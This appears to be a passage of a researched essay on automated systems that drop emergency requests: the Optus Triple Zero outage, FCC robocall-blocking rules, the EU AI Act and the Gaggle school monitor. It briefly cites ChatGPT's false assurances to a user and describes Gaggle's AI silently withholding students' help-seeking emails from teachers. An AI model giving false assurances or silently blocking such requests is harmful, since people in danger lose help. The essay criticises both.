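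An agency could measure missed emergencies without waiting for a real one by having actors call the line with scripted emergencies. Some callers could understate the problem, some could speak in dialect, and some could sound frightened while saying nothing alarming. The agency could then publish how many calls reached a dispatcher and how quickly. It should run the same test on the line as it worked before AI, because human-run lines lose people too. GovTech's *San Diego County Sheriff Uses AI on Non-Emergency Calls* reports that non-emergency callers often spent five to ten minutes on hold before the AI was introduced. Toronto Life's *Toronto police will use AI to reduce wait times for non-emergency calls* describes a caller who waited 12 hours for an operator before the line disconnected her.

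Fasold is less worried about AI on New Orleans' 311 line for city services. He told Axios that a mistake there is "not a tragedy, it's an inconvenience". That is true of most 311 calls, about half of which are only requests for information. But some people in danger call 311 by mistake, and they may not realize they are talking to software. The agency doesn't explicitly tell 911 or 311 callers when an AI has answered, although GovTech reports that the voice is obviously not human. Fasold knows of no city policy for such systems, and there is little national policy either, whereas the European Union classes AI that sorts emergency calls as high-risk.

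## The Optus outage that stopped emergency calls in Australia

Australians in an emergency call 000, known as Triple Zero. Their phone company connects them to an operator at Telstra, the country's largest telecoms company, and the operator transfers them to the police, fire or ambulance service. On September 18, 2025, Optus, a rival of Telstra, stopped carrying most of these calls on part of its network for nearly 14 hours, while ordinary calls recovered almost at once. Customers in South Australia, Western Australia, the Northern Territory and parts of New South Wales tried to reach Triple Zero 605 times, and 455 of those attempts failed.

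The Optus network was an intermediary, though no AI was involved in the outage. It had a legally required backup that was supposed to move emergency calls to a rival's network, and 66 calls got through that way.

Early reports linked the outage to four deaths. Optus later lowered the number to two after hearing from police, according to Information Age's *Optus staff may face termination over fatal Triple Zero outage*. That number is provisional because coroners were still investigating in September 2026, according to The Point's *Triple Zero should be brought under government control, Senate inquiry recommends*. A death after a failed call doesn't show that an ambulance would have arrived in time. The national government can't easily check whether one would have, because privacy rules typically limit it to de-identified data, as the Department of Infrastructure's *Supplementary submission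 to the Environment and Communications References Committee* (2026) explains.

### A precaution that blocked the calls

Optus was upgrading 18 firewalls, devices that control which traffic may pass through a network. Its contractor, Nokia, had upgraded 15 without trouble, according to Surfing Complexity's blog post *Quick takes on the Triple Zero Outage at Optus* (2025). The post discusses the independent review that Optus's board commissioned from Kerry Schott. TelSoc, an Australian telecoms association, republished a detailed account of the review's findings.

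Engineers could upgrade the sixteenth firewall's type without taking equipment out of service, and they had done so six times in the same program. This time an Optus engineer assumed that the firewall needed to be isolated, checked with a colleague, and approved the plan "to err on the side of caution". Isolating it meant locking a gateway, which phones register with to make calls. Locking a gateway is safe only if someone first diverts its traffic. Optus's instructions to Nokia included the lock but didn't clearly include the diversion.

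Nokia's staff then chose a procedure from 2022 that also left out the diversion, although a newer one had worked at the same exchange weeks earlier. Three reviewers approved it. Nokia told Optus that it would lock the gateway that night and got no reply. Nokia rated the work urgent and "no impact", which let it skip a deeper engineering review. The inventory listed the firewall as low risk, so the senior board that examines risky changes didn't review the work either.

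The plan also split the work over two nights, for reasons that remain unclear, which left the gateway locked during the day in between. Finishing in one night would have cut the time it was locked to about six hours.

Schott counted at least ten mistakes and concluded that only a lack of care and discipline could explain them. Surfing Complexity objects that the review doesn't examine why each decision made sense to the person who made it, and notes that the engineer who did the work correctly followed the approved procedure. The objection is fair, but it doesn't excuse the engineers who missed planning meetings. Software that prevented anyone from locking a gateway while emergency calls still depended on it would have stopped the mistake, whether the engineer was careless or was carefully following the wrong instructions. Three human reviewers failed to catch the mistake, perhaps because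 they were all reading the same faulty document.

### Why the backup rarely worked

Phones that lost the gateway soon registered with another one for ordinary calls, but each emergency call needed a fresh registration. If the usual gateway was unavailable, the phone had to select another Optus gateway, another radio technology or another company's network. Australian regulations provide for this last option, known as "camp-on", so that an emergency call can use any network in range. During the outage, 84 emergency calls took another path within Optus and 66 camped on to Telstra or the third operator, TPG.

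Schott was puzzled that so few calls camped on to other networks, according to AAP's *Mistakes, gaps during deadly Optus triple zero outage*. She mainly suspected a timer that controls how long a phone keeps trying to connect an emergency call before it tries something else. Other Australian networks set it to between 150 and 600 seconds. Optus had cut its timer from 600 seconds to 10 so that some Google Pixel 6a phones, which couldn't reconnect to Triple Zero after a failed call, could retry sooner.

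In laboratory tests with the 10-second setting, whether a call got through and how long it took depended heavily on the phone. If the network rejected the call within 10 seconds, an Apple phone typically retried through a second address and often got through. If the network gave no response, phones searched for a 3G signal, which no longer existed because the companies had shut down their 3G networks in 2024. Some phones then reached another company's network after 40 to 60 seconds, and others never did. Samsung phones often tried several routes at once, but even their successful calls frequently took 40 to 60 seconds.

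Callers heard only silence during that time. The review considered it unlikely that people in an emergency would wait so long, according to iTnews' *Optus review uncovers 40-60 second delay with emergency calling camp-on*. Some of the 455 callers may therefore have hung up before the backup could start. The timer was the only significant difference the review found between how Optus and its rivals handled emergency calls, but this doesn't prove that a longer setting would have helped those callers. Optus has since returned the timer to 600 seconds.

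Optus had a simpler version of this failure in November 2023, when its network went down across the country but its 3G towers kept transmitting with no service behind them. Some phones tried to make emergency calls through those towers instead of looking for a rival network. Richard Bean, who reviewed that outage for the government, recommended requiring companies to shut down their towers in such cases so that phones would look for another network. This would have helped little in 2025, because the towers were still carrying ordinary calls and Optus didn't know that anything was wrong.

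In both outages, the backup didn't start because the main path still appeared to be working. The same thing can easily happen with AI. Suppose a crisis chatbot transfers people to counselors, and a monitor switches them to a phone line if the chatbot's server stops responding. If only the transfer breaks, the chatbot keeps chatting and its server keeps responding, so the monitor never switches anyone to the phone line. It would be safer to start the backup whenever a counselor hasn't answered within, for example, 20 seconds. Better still, the chatbot could display the phone number from the beginning, because that doesn't require the software to detect a failure.

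The delay in switching to a backup also matters, because a caller who hears a minute of silence may assume the call has failed. Telling the caller "we are trying another network, please stay on the line" might save some of those calls, provided the phone itself can play the message.

### Thirteen hours of warnings

Staff at Optus and Nokia had several chances to notice the fault.

| Time on September 18 | Warning | What staff did |
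|---|---|---|
| Minutes after work began, shortly after midnight | An alert | Nokia assumed that the planned work had caused it |
| About half an hour later | Another alert | Optus opened an incident and asked Nokia whether the firewall work was responsible, but nobody investigated |
| Checks after the change | More calls were failing | Engineers missed the increase |
| 10:13 a.m. to 2:11 p.m. | Five customers reported that they couldn't reach Triple Zero | Call center staff didn't escalate the reports |
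| 1:31 p.m. | South Australia's ambulance service notified Optus | Optus tested emergency calls, declared a major incident at 1:51, and told Nokia to unlock the gateway at 2:20 |

Optus monitored emergency calls only as a national total, so the failures in a few states were too few to stand out. Triple Zero received 14.6 million calls in 2025, or about 40,000 a day. Assuming Optus carried a quarter of them, it would have handled roughly 5,800 in 14 hours. The 455 failures would be about 8% of that total, but they were 75% of the calls through the affected part of the network, where an average of about 32 of 43 attempts failed each hour. Even with fewer calls overnight, Optus would probably have noticed the problem by early morning if it had counted calls by region.

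An AI intermediary's dashboard can hide a failure in the same way. A platform that measures how many users reach a human might report 98% while every transfer in one language fails. Operators should count failures separately for each language, region, app version and type of request. They should watch the rare types most closely, because failures there barely change the overall rate.

The five customers described the fault accurately. The call center staff followed a script that focused on whether the caller was in immediate danger, and presumably these callers no longer were. One asked for advice on buying a new phone. An AI support agent with the same script would make the same mistake, so its instructions should require it to send any report of a failed emergency call straight to network engineers, even if the caller is now safe.

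Optus was also slow to find the people it had cut off. After a major outage, carriers must contact people whose emergency calls failed to check on their welfare, and refer anyone they can't reach to the emergency services. Newell reports in *Optus triple-0 failure* that Optus knew of about 100 affected callers after 8 p.m. that day and more than 600 by midnight. Schott concluded that a central crisis team should have taken over from the networks unit that evening. She also thought that one of the company's crisis manuals, at more than 40 pages, was too long for anyone to read in a crisis.

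### Test calls

Making a test call is the most direct way to find out whether emergency calls work. A test phone in Adelaide that called Triple Zero every ten minutes could have exposed the fault before 1 a.m. An ordinary call from the same phone would have gone through, so the test has to use the entire emergency path. The Nightly's *Singtel flags Optus minority stake sale as telco faces pressure* reports that Optus has since expanded its automated test calls and created a team to monitor Triple Zero calls constantly.

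One test phone isn't enough, because a quarter of callers got through during the outage. If the test phone had been a model that found another route, its calls would have connected all day and the test would have missed the outage. A useful test needs several common models on each part of the network and should record how long each call takes to connect.

Test calls also compete with real ones. If an operator tested 20 places every five minutes, it would make 5,760 calls a day, or about 14% of all calls to Triple Zero. Frequent tests therefore have to end at an automatic answering point, so they don't check whether a call reaches a person. An operator could check that with a few calls a day that a person answers.

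Asking the public to test their phones would be much worse, because Australia has more than 30 million mobile phones. One test call per phone per year would add about 82,000 calls a day, twice the current total. Schott still recommended encouraging customers to test their own phones, while noting that the rules require carriers to minimize non-genuine calls. When 3G closed, the government preferred that carriers contact affected customers directly, partly to avoid a surge in test calls.

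Some faults appear only under rare conditions. In October 2025 Telstra reported that certain older Samsung phones might fail to reach Triple Zero if the Telstra and Optus networks were both down and only TPG's Vodafone network was available. Routine test calls on a working network would not find this fault, so engineers have to look for it in a laboratory, where they can switch networks off. A new industry code covers network and phone testing, according to *Action on telco consumer protections* (2026), a bulletin from the telecoms regulator, the Australian Communications and Media Authority. The Department of Infrastructure has hired the University of Technology Sydney to help the three mobile operators run end-to-end tests every six months. Those tests can reveal a phone that has trouble switching to another network for an emergency call, but they will miss any outage that begins and ends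 between tests.

The equivalent test for an AI intermediary is a scripted request for help that enters where a user's request would and counts as delivered only when a human acknowledges it. The software must not be able to recognize the test, or it might handle it differently from a real request. The human helpers do need a way to recognize it, at least afterwards, so that they don't send an ambulance.

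### Australia's response by late 2026

Bean's review of the 2023 outage had already led the government to create a Triple Zero custodian, a role in the infrastructure department that oversees the whole emergency-call system. The custodian logs outages, passes information between carriers and emergency services, and can demand information, but ACMA handles enforcement. In late 2025 the custodian asked ACMA for the first time to issue a direction, which required Optus to provide its policies for responding to outages and details of how it tests before changing its systems.

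Optus accepted all 21 of Schott's recommendations and promised financial penalties for some staff. Like carriers in the United States, it has a legal duty to carry emergency calls. In July 2026 the regulator took Optus to the Federal Court, alleging that it breached two obligations on 1,005 occasions (ACMA, 2026). The maximum penalty is A$250,000 per contravention. Optus companies had paid more than A$12 million over the 2023 outage, but that did not prevent another.

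The companies have also been disconnecting phones that can't reliably reach Triple Zero. They blocked about 276,000 when 3G closed in October 2024, and told the government they would have to block about 49,000 Samsung phones that no software update can fix. Blocking is harsh because owners also lose ordinary calls, but they learn about the problem when their service stops rather than during an emergency.

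In September 2026 a Senate committee recommended that the government consider having a public body answer Triple Zero calls instead of Telstra. It also called for a way to text Triple Zero, reliability standards backed by substantial penalties, and mandatory roaming, which would let customers use a rival's network for ordinary calls and texts when their own is unavailable. Senators from the governing Labor party opposed mandatory roaming, and opposition Coalition senators wanted to wait for a competition inquiry. The committee also recommended an independent inquiry into ACMA's role, according to Information Age's *Triple Zero should be taken out of Telstra’s hands* (2026).

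Roaming would give people another way to reach help during a complete outage. It might not have helped in September 2025, because phones would still have had to detect that Optus was "unavailable" while it was carrying ordinary calls. A public operator wouldn't have solved that problem either, because the calls failed before they reached Telstra's operators.

Telstra's own network failed in July 2026. The company told the Senate inquiry that 604 Triple Zero calls encountered an error, according to *Damning Telstra evidence shows consequences of Albanese Government inaction*, a press release from The Nationals, an opposition party. Telstra admitted that it had received warnings about a software fault and hadn't completed an update that might have prevented the outage.

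Another major Optus outage on September 11, 2026 lasted about 76 minutes and affected customers in three states and the Northern Territory. The company says its monitoring identified the problem within minutes, compared with more than 13 hours the year before. Optus referred 46 failed emergency calls to police, who found that nobody needed further help, according to Information Age's *Another Optus mobile outage blocks 46 Triple Zero calls* (2026). Optus had also become much faster at checking on callers, but camp-on had still not connected those 46 calls.

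## Rules that forbid blocking an emergency call

Optus cut off emergency calls by accident, but phone companies also block calls on purpose. American carriers use statistical analysis to stop suspected robocalls before the phone rings. Their regulator, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), estimated in *Advanced Methods to Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2025) that illegal and unwanted calls cost consumers $13.5 billion a year. The FCC encourages blocking for that reason, but it has also written rules to keep the filters from blocking emergency calls. Those rules are precise enough to serve as a specification for other automated filters.

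### Calls to 911 and calls from it

eCFR's *§ 64.1200 Delivery restrictions*, the government's online text of the rule as of July 2026, lets carriers block voice calls on two grounds, but not "if the call is an emergency call placed to 911". First, a carrier may block calls that "reasonable analytics" identify as unwanted, provided the customer can opt out. Second, it may block calls without offering an opt-out, but only if they fit a pattern that is highly likely to be illegal and people oversee the blocking.

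The ban took effect on October 14, 2020, through the FCC's *Advanced Methods To Target and Eliminate Unlawful Robocalls* (2020). The FCC's explanation of the ban, but not the rule itself, allowed a carrier to block a 911 call if it knew "without a doubt" that the call was unlawful. A statistical filter can hardly meet that standard, because it produces only a probability. The FCC accepted that some illegal calls would reach 911, and reasoned that 911 centers are best equipped to decide how to handle them.

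This is a pass-through property with a condition that software can check exactly. If the carrier checks for 911 before it runs any analysis, the filter's accuracy doesn't affect whether the call goes through. Without that check, some genuine callers would look like fraudsters. For example, phones that carriers donate for emergency use have no service contract, so their calling number appears as 911 followed by seven digits from the handset's identifier. That isn't a valid phone number, and carriers must block calls from numbers on a "do-not-originate" list, which may include invalid numbers.

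Calls from a 911 center have weaker protection than calls to 911. When a center calls back someone who hung up, the carrier must make "all reasonable efforts" not to block the call. The protection is probably weaker because a carrier knows which number a caller dialed, but callers can fake the number they are calling from. If carriers had to pass every call that appeared to come from a 911 center, robocallers would start displaying those centers' numbers. The FCC declined to create a list of critical numbers that carriers must never block, partly to avoid such abuse.

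Caller ID authentication, in which the caller's carrier vouches for the number, could eventually support a stronger duty, but the standard system doesn't work on older networks that don't use internet technology. USTelecom, a trade association, told the FCC that carriers already sometimes have to troubleshoot to get public safety calls through.

The exemption also covers only 911, so a filter could mistakenly block a call to 988 (the national suicide and crisis line), a poison center or a women's shelter. The FCC (2025) has proposed that blocking software consider whether a call came from abroad, which could make such mistakes more likely when an American overseas calls a U.S. crisis line. The FCC could exempt these numbers too, because they are also known in advance.

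### Telling the caller

Other rules make it harder for a carrier to block a call silently. A carrier that blocks a call based on analytics must immediately return a code, and every carrier along the route must pass it back. Since March 25, 2026, the only code allowed for this on internet-based networks has been SIP 603+, according to *Federal Communications Commission*, a report by the GAO, Congress's auditor. SIP is the protocol that sets up internet calls. The older code, 603, reads "Decline", as if the other person had refused the call. The new one reads "Network Blocked" and must include contact details for disputing the block. TCN, a call-center technology company, had told the FCC that it took 10 to 20 hours to trace one wrongful block and report it to the right carrier.

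The carrier must also list on its website a single contact point for reporting blocking errors, and it must handle complaints for free. If it finds that it wrongly blocked a caller, it must promptly stop blocking them. The person being called can ask for a list of calls that certain analytics programs blocked in the previous 28 days, and the carrier must provide it within three business days.

These duties help correct a filter, but they are too slow for someone in danger. They also suit businesses better than individuals, because a caller's equipment may need changes before it can read the new code. A person at home may notice only that the call failed. If the code crosses an older network, it can come back as a plain 603 without the contact details. Carriers don't have to send a code when they block a call because of a do-not-originate list or at a customer's request.

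The rule for text messages gives the sender a much clearer warning. When text-to-911 was just starting, the FCC worried that people would text for help and wrongly believe that 911 had received the message. The FCC's *Facilitating the Deployment of Text-to-911 and Other Next Generation 911 Applications* (2013) therefore required mobile carriers and many texting apps to send an automatic "bounce-back" message when the service isn't available, telling the sender so and saying that they should contact emergency services another way. The rule was still in force in August 2026 (eCFR, *§ 9.10 911 Service*), and it also applies when an overloaded 911 center temporarily stops accepting texts.

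The first statement corrects the false belief, and the second gives the sender an independent way to get help. ChatGPT's false assurances to Allan Brooks did the opposite. The FCC applied the rule even to apps that might never support 911, because people who can text any phone number are likely to assume they can text 911 too. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot that sounds able to alert someone. If it can't, it should immediately tell the user and give them a number to call.

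However, the rule doesn't require a company to send a bounce-back if the text failed because of a fault in the 911 center's network that nobody had reported to the company. The FCC also chose not to require one every time a delivery confirmation fails to arrive, since the cause may be outside the company's control. A sender who hears nothing therefore can't tell whether the text arrived. Email standards similarly require a server that accepts a message to deliver it or report the failure, but a crashed server can't report anything. It is safer for an intermediary to confirm success, and to tell people beforehand what to do if they don't get a confirmation within, say, a minute.

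### Kari's Law

A ban on blocking 911 calls helps only if the call reaches the carrier. In December 2013, Kari Hunt's estranged husband stabbed her to death in a motel room in Marshall, Texas. Her nine-year-old daughter tried to call 911 four times from the room's phone, but none of the calls went through because the motel's phone system required guests to dial 9 first for an outside line.

Kari's Law, which Congress passed in 2018 after a campaign by Kari Hunt's father, requires phone systems in places such as offices and hotels to let people dial 911 without a prefix. If a system can do so without an upgrade, it must also alert a front desk or similar location when someone calls 911. The law covers systems made, sold or installed after February 16, 2020, so a guest in a hotel with an older system may still need a prefix, and may not find out until they call.

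After Kerry Power's death, Britain's police watchdog campaigned to teach the public about pressing 55. After Hunt's similar death in the United States, Congress required multi-line phone systems to let people dial 911 without a prefix, as they already knew to do. The American approach is better because it also protects people who never hear about a campaign. However, it makes accidental calls easier, since an office worker who dials 9 for an outside line and then presses 1 twice will reach 911.

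Chatbots can have the same problem as the motel's phone. If a company's support bot transfers people to a human only when they type "agent", a frightened person has to guess that word, just as they would have to guess a dialing prefix. The bot should also accept "human", "person", "call someone" and the equivalents in other languages.

### False callers

American mobile carriers must pass on every 911 call without first checking whether the caller is a customer. The FCC introduced this rule in the 1990s, when such checks could involve asking for a credit card number and dangerously delay the call. The rule lets people call 911 from a phone with no service contract. In *911 community, others provide input in FCC proceeding on non-service-initialized (NSI) devices*, Toone gives victims of domestic violence as an example of people this helps. But 911 centers usually can't identify these phones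 or call them back, which makes the phones attractive to prank callers.

The FCC's *911 Call-Forwarding Requirements for Non-Service-Initialized Phones* (2015) collects figures on the abuse of 911 through these phones. Tennessee received more than 10,000 calls from them in three months of 2008, and only 188 were valid emergencies. The state also said that one child's calls in a single night nearly stopped a center from receiving real ones. In North Carolina, 91% of 159,129 calls in one month were not emergencies, including 11,395 that the state classed as malicious.

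But the other 9% in North Carolina come to nearly 15,000 calls, which officials could count only because the calls had reached a person. A filter that treated all phones without service as suspicious would have blocked those too.

The National Emergency Number Association, which represents 911 professionals, at first wanted to keep the duty, but by 2013 it had concluded that the duty did more harm than good. In 2015 the FCC proposed ending the duty after a six-month transition, arguing that cheap phone plans had made the duty less necessary. Emergency-calling groups disagreed about the proposal, and the duty was still in the rules in August 2026.

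A narrower solution may be to block only the handsets that repeat callers use. In California, 266 repeat callers made more than 77,000 calls to 911 between October 2007 and May 2008, an average of about 290 each, mainly from phones without service. The FCC allows a carrier to block a particular handset if a 911 center has identified it as the source of fraudulent calls and asks for the block under local procedures, so the decision rests with the 911 center. Systems that block smuggled phones in prisons must also let 911 calls through unless the 911 center has declined them.

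Blocking a handset is still risky, because the child who played with the phone may one day need it to call for help. Public safety groups also complained in 2008 that carriers, citing technical and legal concerns, had refused to block handsets. Moving a repeat caller to the back of the queue would be safer, because the call would still get an answer when the center is quiet. This wouldn't stop a coordinated attack from hundreds of phones, a risk that officials in Clinton County, Illinois, raised with the FCC.

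### When there is no number to exempt

The FCC's ban works because the caller identifies the call as an emergency by dialing 911. Someone who types "I can't do this anymore" to a chatbot hasn't explicitly identified an emergency, so state laws on chatbots and suicide risk depend on software to recognize the danger. The table compares other possible ways to identify an emergency.

| What triggers the exemption | What the operator can guarantee | Who could still lose a request | How a false caller could exploit it |
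|---|---|---|---|
| A dedicated number or address | Everything sent there reaches a human | People who use another channel | By flooding it |
| A button that asks for a person | Every press reaches a human | People who can't or don't press it | By automating the presses |
| A list of trusted senders | Every message from a verified sender reaches a human | Everyone who isn't on the list | By stealing a sender's account |
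| A list of words | Every message with a listed word reaches a human | People who use other words or misspell them | By adding a listed word |
| A classifier's judgment | Only an error rate measured on past messages | People whom the classifier misreads | By imitating an urgent message |

An operator can use several of these conditions at once and pass on any request that meets at least one. Each added condition protects more people but also gives false callers another way to get through. Word lists are probably the worst choice on their own, because spammers can copy the words in seconds and many people in danger never use them.

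Flooding is a greater threat online than on the phone. California's repeat callers had to make each call themselves, but a program can send thousands of requests a minute. The operator could require users to log in and limit each account's requests, but this would shut out people who have lost their password or are using a borrowed phone. A compromise is to accept requests from everyone and answer the first from each account or device before any repeats. An attacker with thousands of fake accounts could still cause long delays, so users would need an independent way to reach help.

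### The EU AI Act

The FCC's ban protects a call only until it reaches the 911 center. The center can then let AI answer it, as New Orleans does for some crash calls. Annex III of the European Union's AI Act covers this next stage, classing AI as high-risk if it is intended to evaluate and classify emergency calls, or to dispatch emergency services or set their priorities.

The developer of such a system must manage its risks, test it against measures chosen in advance, and build it to keep logs automatically. The developer must also give buyers instructions that state the system's accuracy, which the Ohio 911 center with the translation system never received. The organization that uses the system must assign trained people to oversee it. If the system causes a death or seriously harms someone's health, the developer must report this to the authorities.

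But the Act sets no maximum rate of missed emergencies and doesn't require doubtful calls to go to a human. Operators have to inform people when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, but not when it has dropped their request. Overseers must be able to halt the system in a "safe state", which on an emergency line could mean either passing calls on or holding them. The reporting duty is also weak when a call is dropped silently, because the developer may never learn that the caller died. The logs could help investigators find such a call, but only if someone checks them.

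An AI version of Britain's silent-call filter might therefore comply with the Act if its developer tested and documented it well. A rule as short as the FCC's, such as one forbidding AI to end an emergency call, would close much of this gap. New Orleans' tool already meets that standard.

Whether the Act treats a system as high-risk also depends on what the developer intends it to do. It is unclear whether an agent like San Diego's, which answers a non-emergency line but has to recognize emergencies, would qualify. A general-purpose chatbot probably would not, even if people in danger turn to it first. The European Commission has issued draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the digital omnibus*.

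None of these high-risk duties apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect on July 27 postponed them, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties for systems listed in Annex III now start on December 2, 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The original Act gave public authorities until August 2030 to bring older systems into compliance. An emergency center that buys AI before then can include a term in the contract that bans the AI from ending calls.

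## A school monitor that intercepted students' emails

The FCC's ban protects people who dial 911, but a teenager in distress may prefer to email a teacher. Student journalists in Lawrence, Kansas, found that Gaggle, an AI tool the city's public schools used to look for students at risk, could stop such an email from reaching the teacher. The company behind Gaggle says it partners with about 1,500 school districts, according to The Washington Post's *AI safety tool sparks student backlash after flagging art as porn* (2025).

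### How Gaggle handled an email

The district bought Gaggle in August 2023 for about $162,000 over three years and switched it on that November. Gaggle scanned students' school Google accounts, including email, documents and photos, for signs of self-harm, violence, bullying and drug use.

When the AI flagged something, a human reviewer working for Gaggle checked it and alerted the school if it seemed serious. If the danger was imminent, Gaggle phoned school officials. In rare cases where nobody answered, it might ask the police to check on the student, according to Fortune (2025). The Pitch's *‘Unapologetically loud’* (2024) reports that job postings offered reviewers $10 an hour to check at least 250 items an hour, which leaves at most about 14 seconds for each. Gaggle says it audits reviewers' accuracy.

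Gaggle also held back emails that it flagged. Lawrence Public Schools' *Gaggle Safety Management System*, a question-and-answer page for families, didn't mention this, and answered "No" to whether Gaggle censors students' words and work. But in a reply to a records request, which appears in Budington's *Gaggle audits by Kansas' USD 497*, the district wrote that Gaggle "temporarily blocked" the items it identified and immediately contacted an administrator.

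Holding a message can make sense when the message would harm the person receiving it. In the same exchange, Gaggle pointed to a case in Michigan where it had stopped a sexual predator's explicit videos from reaching an 11-year-old. A student's email about suicidal thoughts doesn't endanger the teacher who reads it, so there is no similar reason to hold it.

### The students' test

In the spring of 2024, editors of The Budget, Lawrence High School's student newspaper, tested what Gaggle would stop. One of them, Natasha Torkzaban, emailed the paper's faculty adviser that she was "worried about her mental health", although she wasn't. According to Kautsch's *In loco parentis, or just plain loco*, a lawsuit she later joined alleges that the adviser never received the email because Gaggle and the district had seized it.

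The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school board’s spyware renewal leaves student journalists’ concerns unresolved* reports that the software flagged a test email containing the word "suicide" and sent it to a Gaggle representative, who forwarded it to school administrators. The teacher never got it, and nobody told the student.

This was a silent drop, even though an administrator saw the email. An administrator may well be better trained to help than a teacher, but the student would have known only that a trusted adult had not replied, and might have concluded that the adult didn't care.

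A tool that looks for distress should flag an email like Torkzaban's, because the software couldn't detect that Torkzaban had made the problem up. Kautsch, a First Amendment lawyer, questions what purpose it serves to flag an email about a problem that doesn't exist. The fault was that the software also stopped the email. A more accurate detector would not have fixed this, because it would have intercepted more genuine requests for help.

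According to an article on the website Xira, the lawsuit also alleges that Gaggle censored messages containing "called me a", "called her a", "very uncomfortable" or "my mental health". A student reporting bullying or harassment could easily use any of the first three. Yet Smith reports in *School District Seeks Dismissal of Spying Suit* that Gaggle also failed to detect some of the journalists' test messages about self-harm, without saying how many or how they were worded.

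A district spokeswoman, Julie Boyle, said in April 2024 that the district had changed the settings so that Gaggle would no longer block students' emails to teachers in this way. The editors could have checked this with more tests, but one of them, Jack Tell, says administrators told them to stop testing.

Gaggle kept intercepting other emails. That fall Suzana Kennedy, also an editor, asked the district for records of what Gaggle had flagged. She says that Gaggle intercepted the district's reply, and that administrators, who were in charge of the software, took more than a month to discover this. Kennedy finally got the records through a teacher. The lawsuit also alleges that Gaggle seized a student's email to his parents as late as April 2025.

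### What the alerts show

The records list more than 1,200 incidents from November 2023 to September 2024. School officials judged nearly two-thirds of them, about 800, to be non-issues. More than 200 of the false alarms came from homework, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district sued in federal court* (2025). Officials also questioned a girl who had written "I wanted to kill" in an email to her grandmother, and she explained that she meant a fly.

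The 1,200 incidents were only the alerts that reached the district. In July 2024 the superintendent, Anthony Lewis, said that Gaggle had flagged 260,000 items. The district had acted on 1,000 of those, and 28 were "possible student situations", Gaggle's term for an imminent threat to the student or someone else. Lewis's figures don't separate emails from documents or show how long Gaggle held each item. If Gaggle held every flagged email until a reviewer cleared it, many messages that weren't among the 1,200 incidents were also delayed.

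Two false alarms for every useful alert is a tolerable rate for a tool that searches for suicidal students. The district received about four alerts a day, which staff could reasonably check. But the harm from a false alarm depends on what else happens to the student. Security guards took Opal Morris out of class for questioning after Gaggle flagged her photography, and she later found that Gaggle had deleted her portrait of two girls in tank tops. The Budget reported that some art students waited four months to get their pictures back.

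The figures don't show how many students in danger Gaggle missed. The 28 serious cases could come from a tool that caught 90% of such cases and missed three, or from one that caught 10% and missed about 250. When Budington asked in 2024 for audits of the software's effectiveness, the district had none. Companies keep most of the data schools would need to judge such software, according to a second Fortune article (2025).

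Missed emergencies matter more if people rely on the monitor. Torkzaban said that some students who receive a worrying message from a friend don't report it, because they assume a teacher can already see it. If Gaggle misses that message, or if the friend sent it from a personal account that Gaggle doesn't scan, no adult will find out.

The district could estimate how many warning signs Gaggle misses with little effort. Whenever staff learn from a friend, a parent or a hospital that a student was suicidal, they could check the student's school account for warning signs that Gaggle didn't flag. This would mean reading more of the student's messages, so staff should ask the family first. Staff could also send scripted messages from test accounts, as the editors did.

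### Claims that Gaggle saved lives

Lewis said that Gaggle had helped staff "intervene and save lives". By April 2024, Boyle had counted 31 cases in which Gaggle had let administrators step in when a student might have harmed themselves or others. Three months later, Lewis reported only 28 serious cases, so the two were probably counting different things.

A school counselor in Vancouver, Washington, told reporters that Gaggle produced three or four alerts a month there, and that the district contacted parents immediately about half of them. Often the family hadn't known. The counselor called Gaggle "good for catching suicide and self-harm". The counselor's account is credible evidence that alerts sometimes identify students whom nobody else has noticed.

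Gaggle's own numbers are harder to believe. The company cited a survey in which users reported that safety platforms had prevented a median of one suicide per 200 students over two years. At that rate, a district with 10,000 students would have prevented 50 suicides in two years. Gaggle also estimates that it saved 5,790 lives between 2018 and 2023. McCoy (2024), in *Spyware turned this Kansas high school into a ‘red zone’*, doubts this because fewer than 10,000 Americans aged 10 to 24 die by suicide each year.

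Gaggle told McCoy that the head of its safety team reviews each of its most serious alerts and counts a life saved if the school's response prevented a death. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the alert, so the figure depends on the reviewer's judgment. When McCoy asked about lives lost, the company said it had heard of no case in which a student died despite an alert, but that privacy rules prevented it from confirming this. A student who died without triggering an alert wouldn't be in either total.

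Even if all these claims are true, they support sending alerts but not holding emails, because an administrator can act on an alert just as quickly if the teacher also gets the email.

### The lawsuit and the new software

Nine current and former students sued the district in August 2025. They allege that Gaggle's searches and seizures violated their First and Fourth Amendment rights, and that it "frequently intercepts" requests for help before they reach teachers, counselors and parents.

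The district denies breaking the law. It argues that Gaggle "merely flagged and temporarily quarantined" material, that students have no reasonable expectation of privacy on school platforms, and that federal law permits and perhaps requires such monitoring. It cites the Children's Internet Protection Act, which requires schools to block access to obscene or harmful content. That requirement gives a school little reason to hold a student's email about her mental health to a teacher.

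The district also says students could have used Microsoft 365, which it provided without monitoring, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Lawrence school district acknowledges quiet switch from Gaggle in court documents*. This was an independent path in principle, but a student would have needed to know that Gaggle might stop an email sent from the Google account and that the Microsoft account was unmonitored.

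In October 2025 the district asked the court to dismiss much of the case, partly because it no longer used Gaggle. It didn't mention that it had replaced Gaggle with ManagedMethods, a similar product. The new contract cost $14,700 a year, below the $20,000 that would require a school board vote, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *School district replaces Gaggle with new monitoring software without board vote* (2025). The district later used the phrase "temporarily quarantined" for both products, which suggests that the new one can hold emails too.

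In April 2026 Judge Kathryn Vratil ruled that switching vendors didn't end the case. She wrote that the defendants otherwise "have not ceased or altered their challenged behavior", according to The Lawrence Times' *Lawrence school district must answer record requests from plaintiffs*. She dismissed the claims of students who had graduated and removed the school board and two administrators as defendants, but let the constitutional claims against the district continue.

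Vratil also found that the district had broken the state's open records law by failing to answer student journalists' requests about the new software. The superintendent, Jeanice Swift, testified that concerns about student privacy and the breadth of the requests had caused the delay. In June the judge ruled that the district had not acted in good faith (*Federal judge orders Lawrence school district to pay attorney fees to students*, Lawrence Journal-World, 2026). In July she ordered it to pay more than $113,000 in legal fees (*Kansas students win records battle in ongoing AI lawsuit*, Schneider, 2026). A jury trial is due to start on January 4, 2027, so no court has yet decided whether Gaggle intercepted requests for help as the students allege.

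### What a mail server owes the sender

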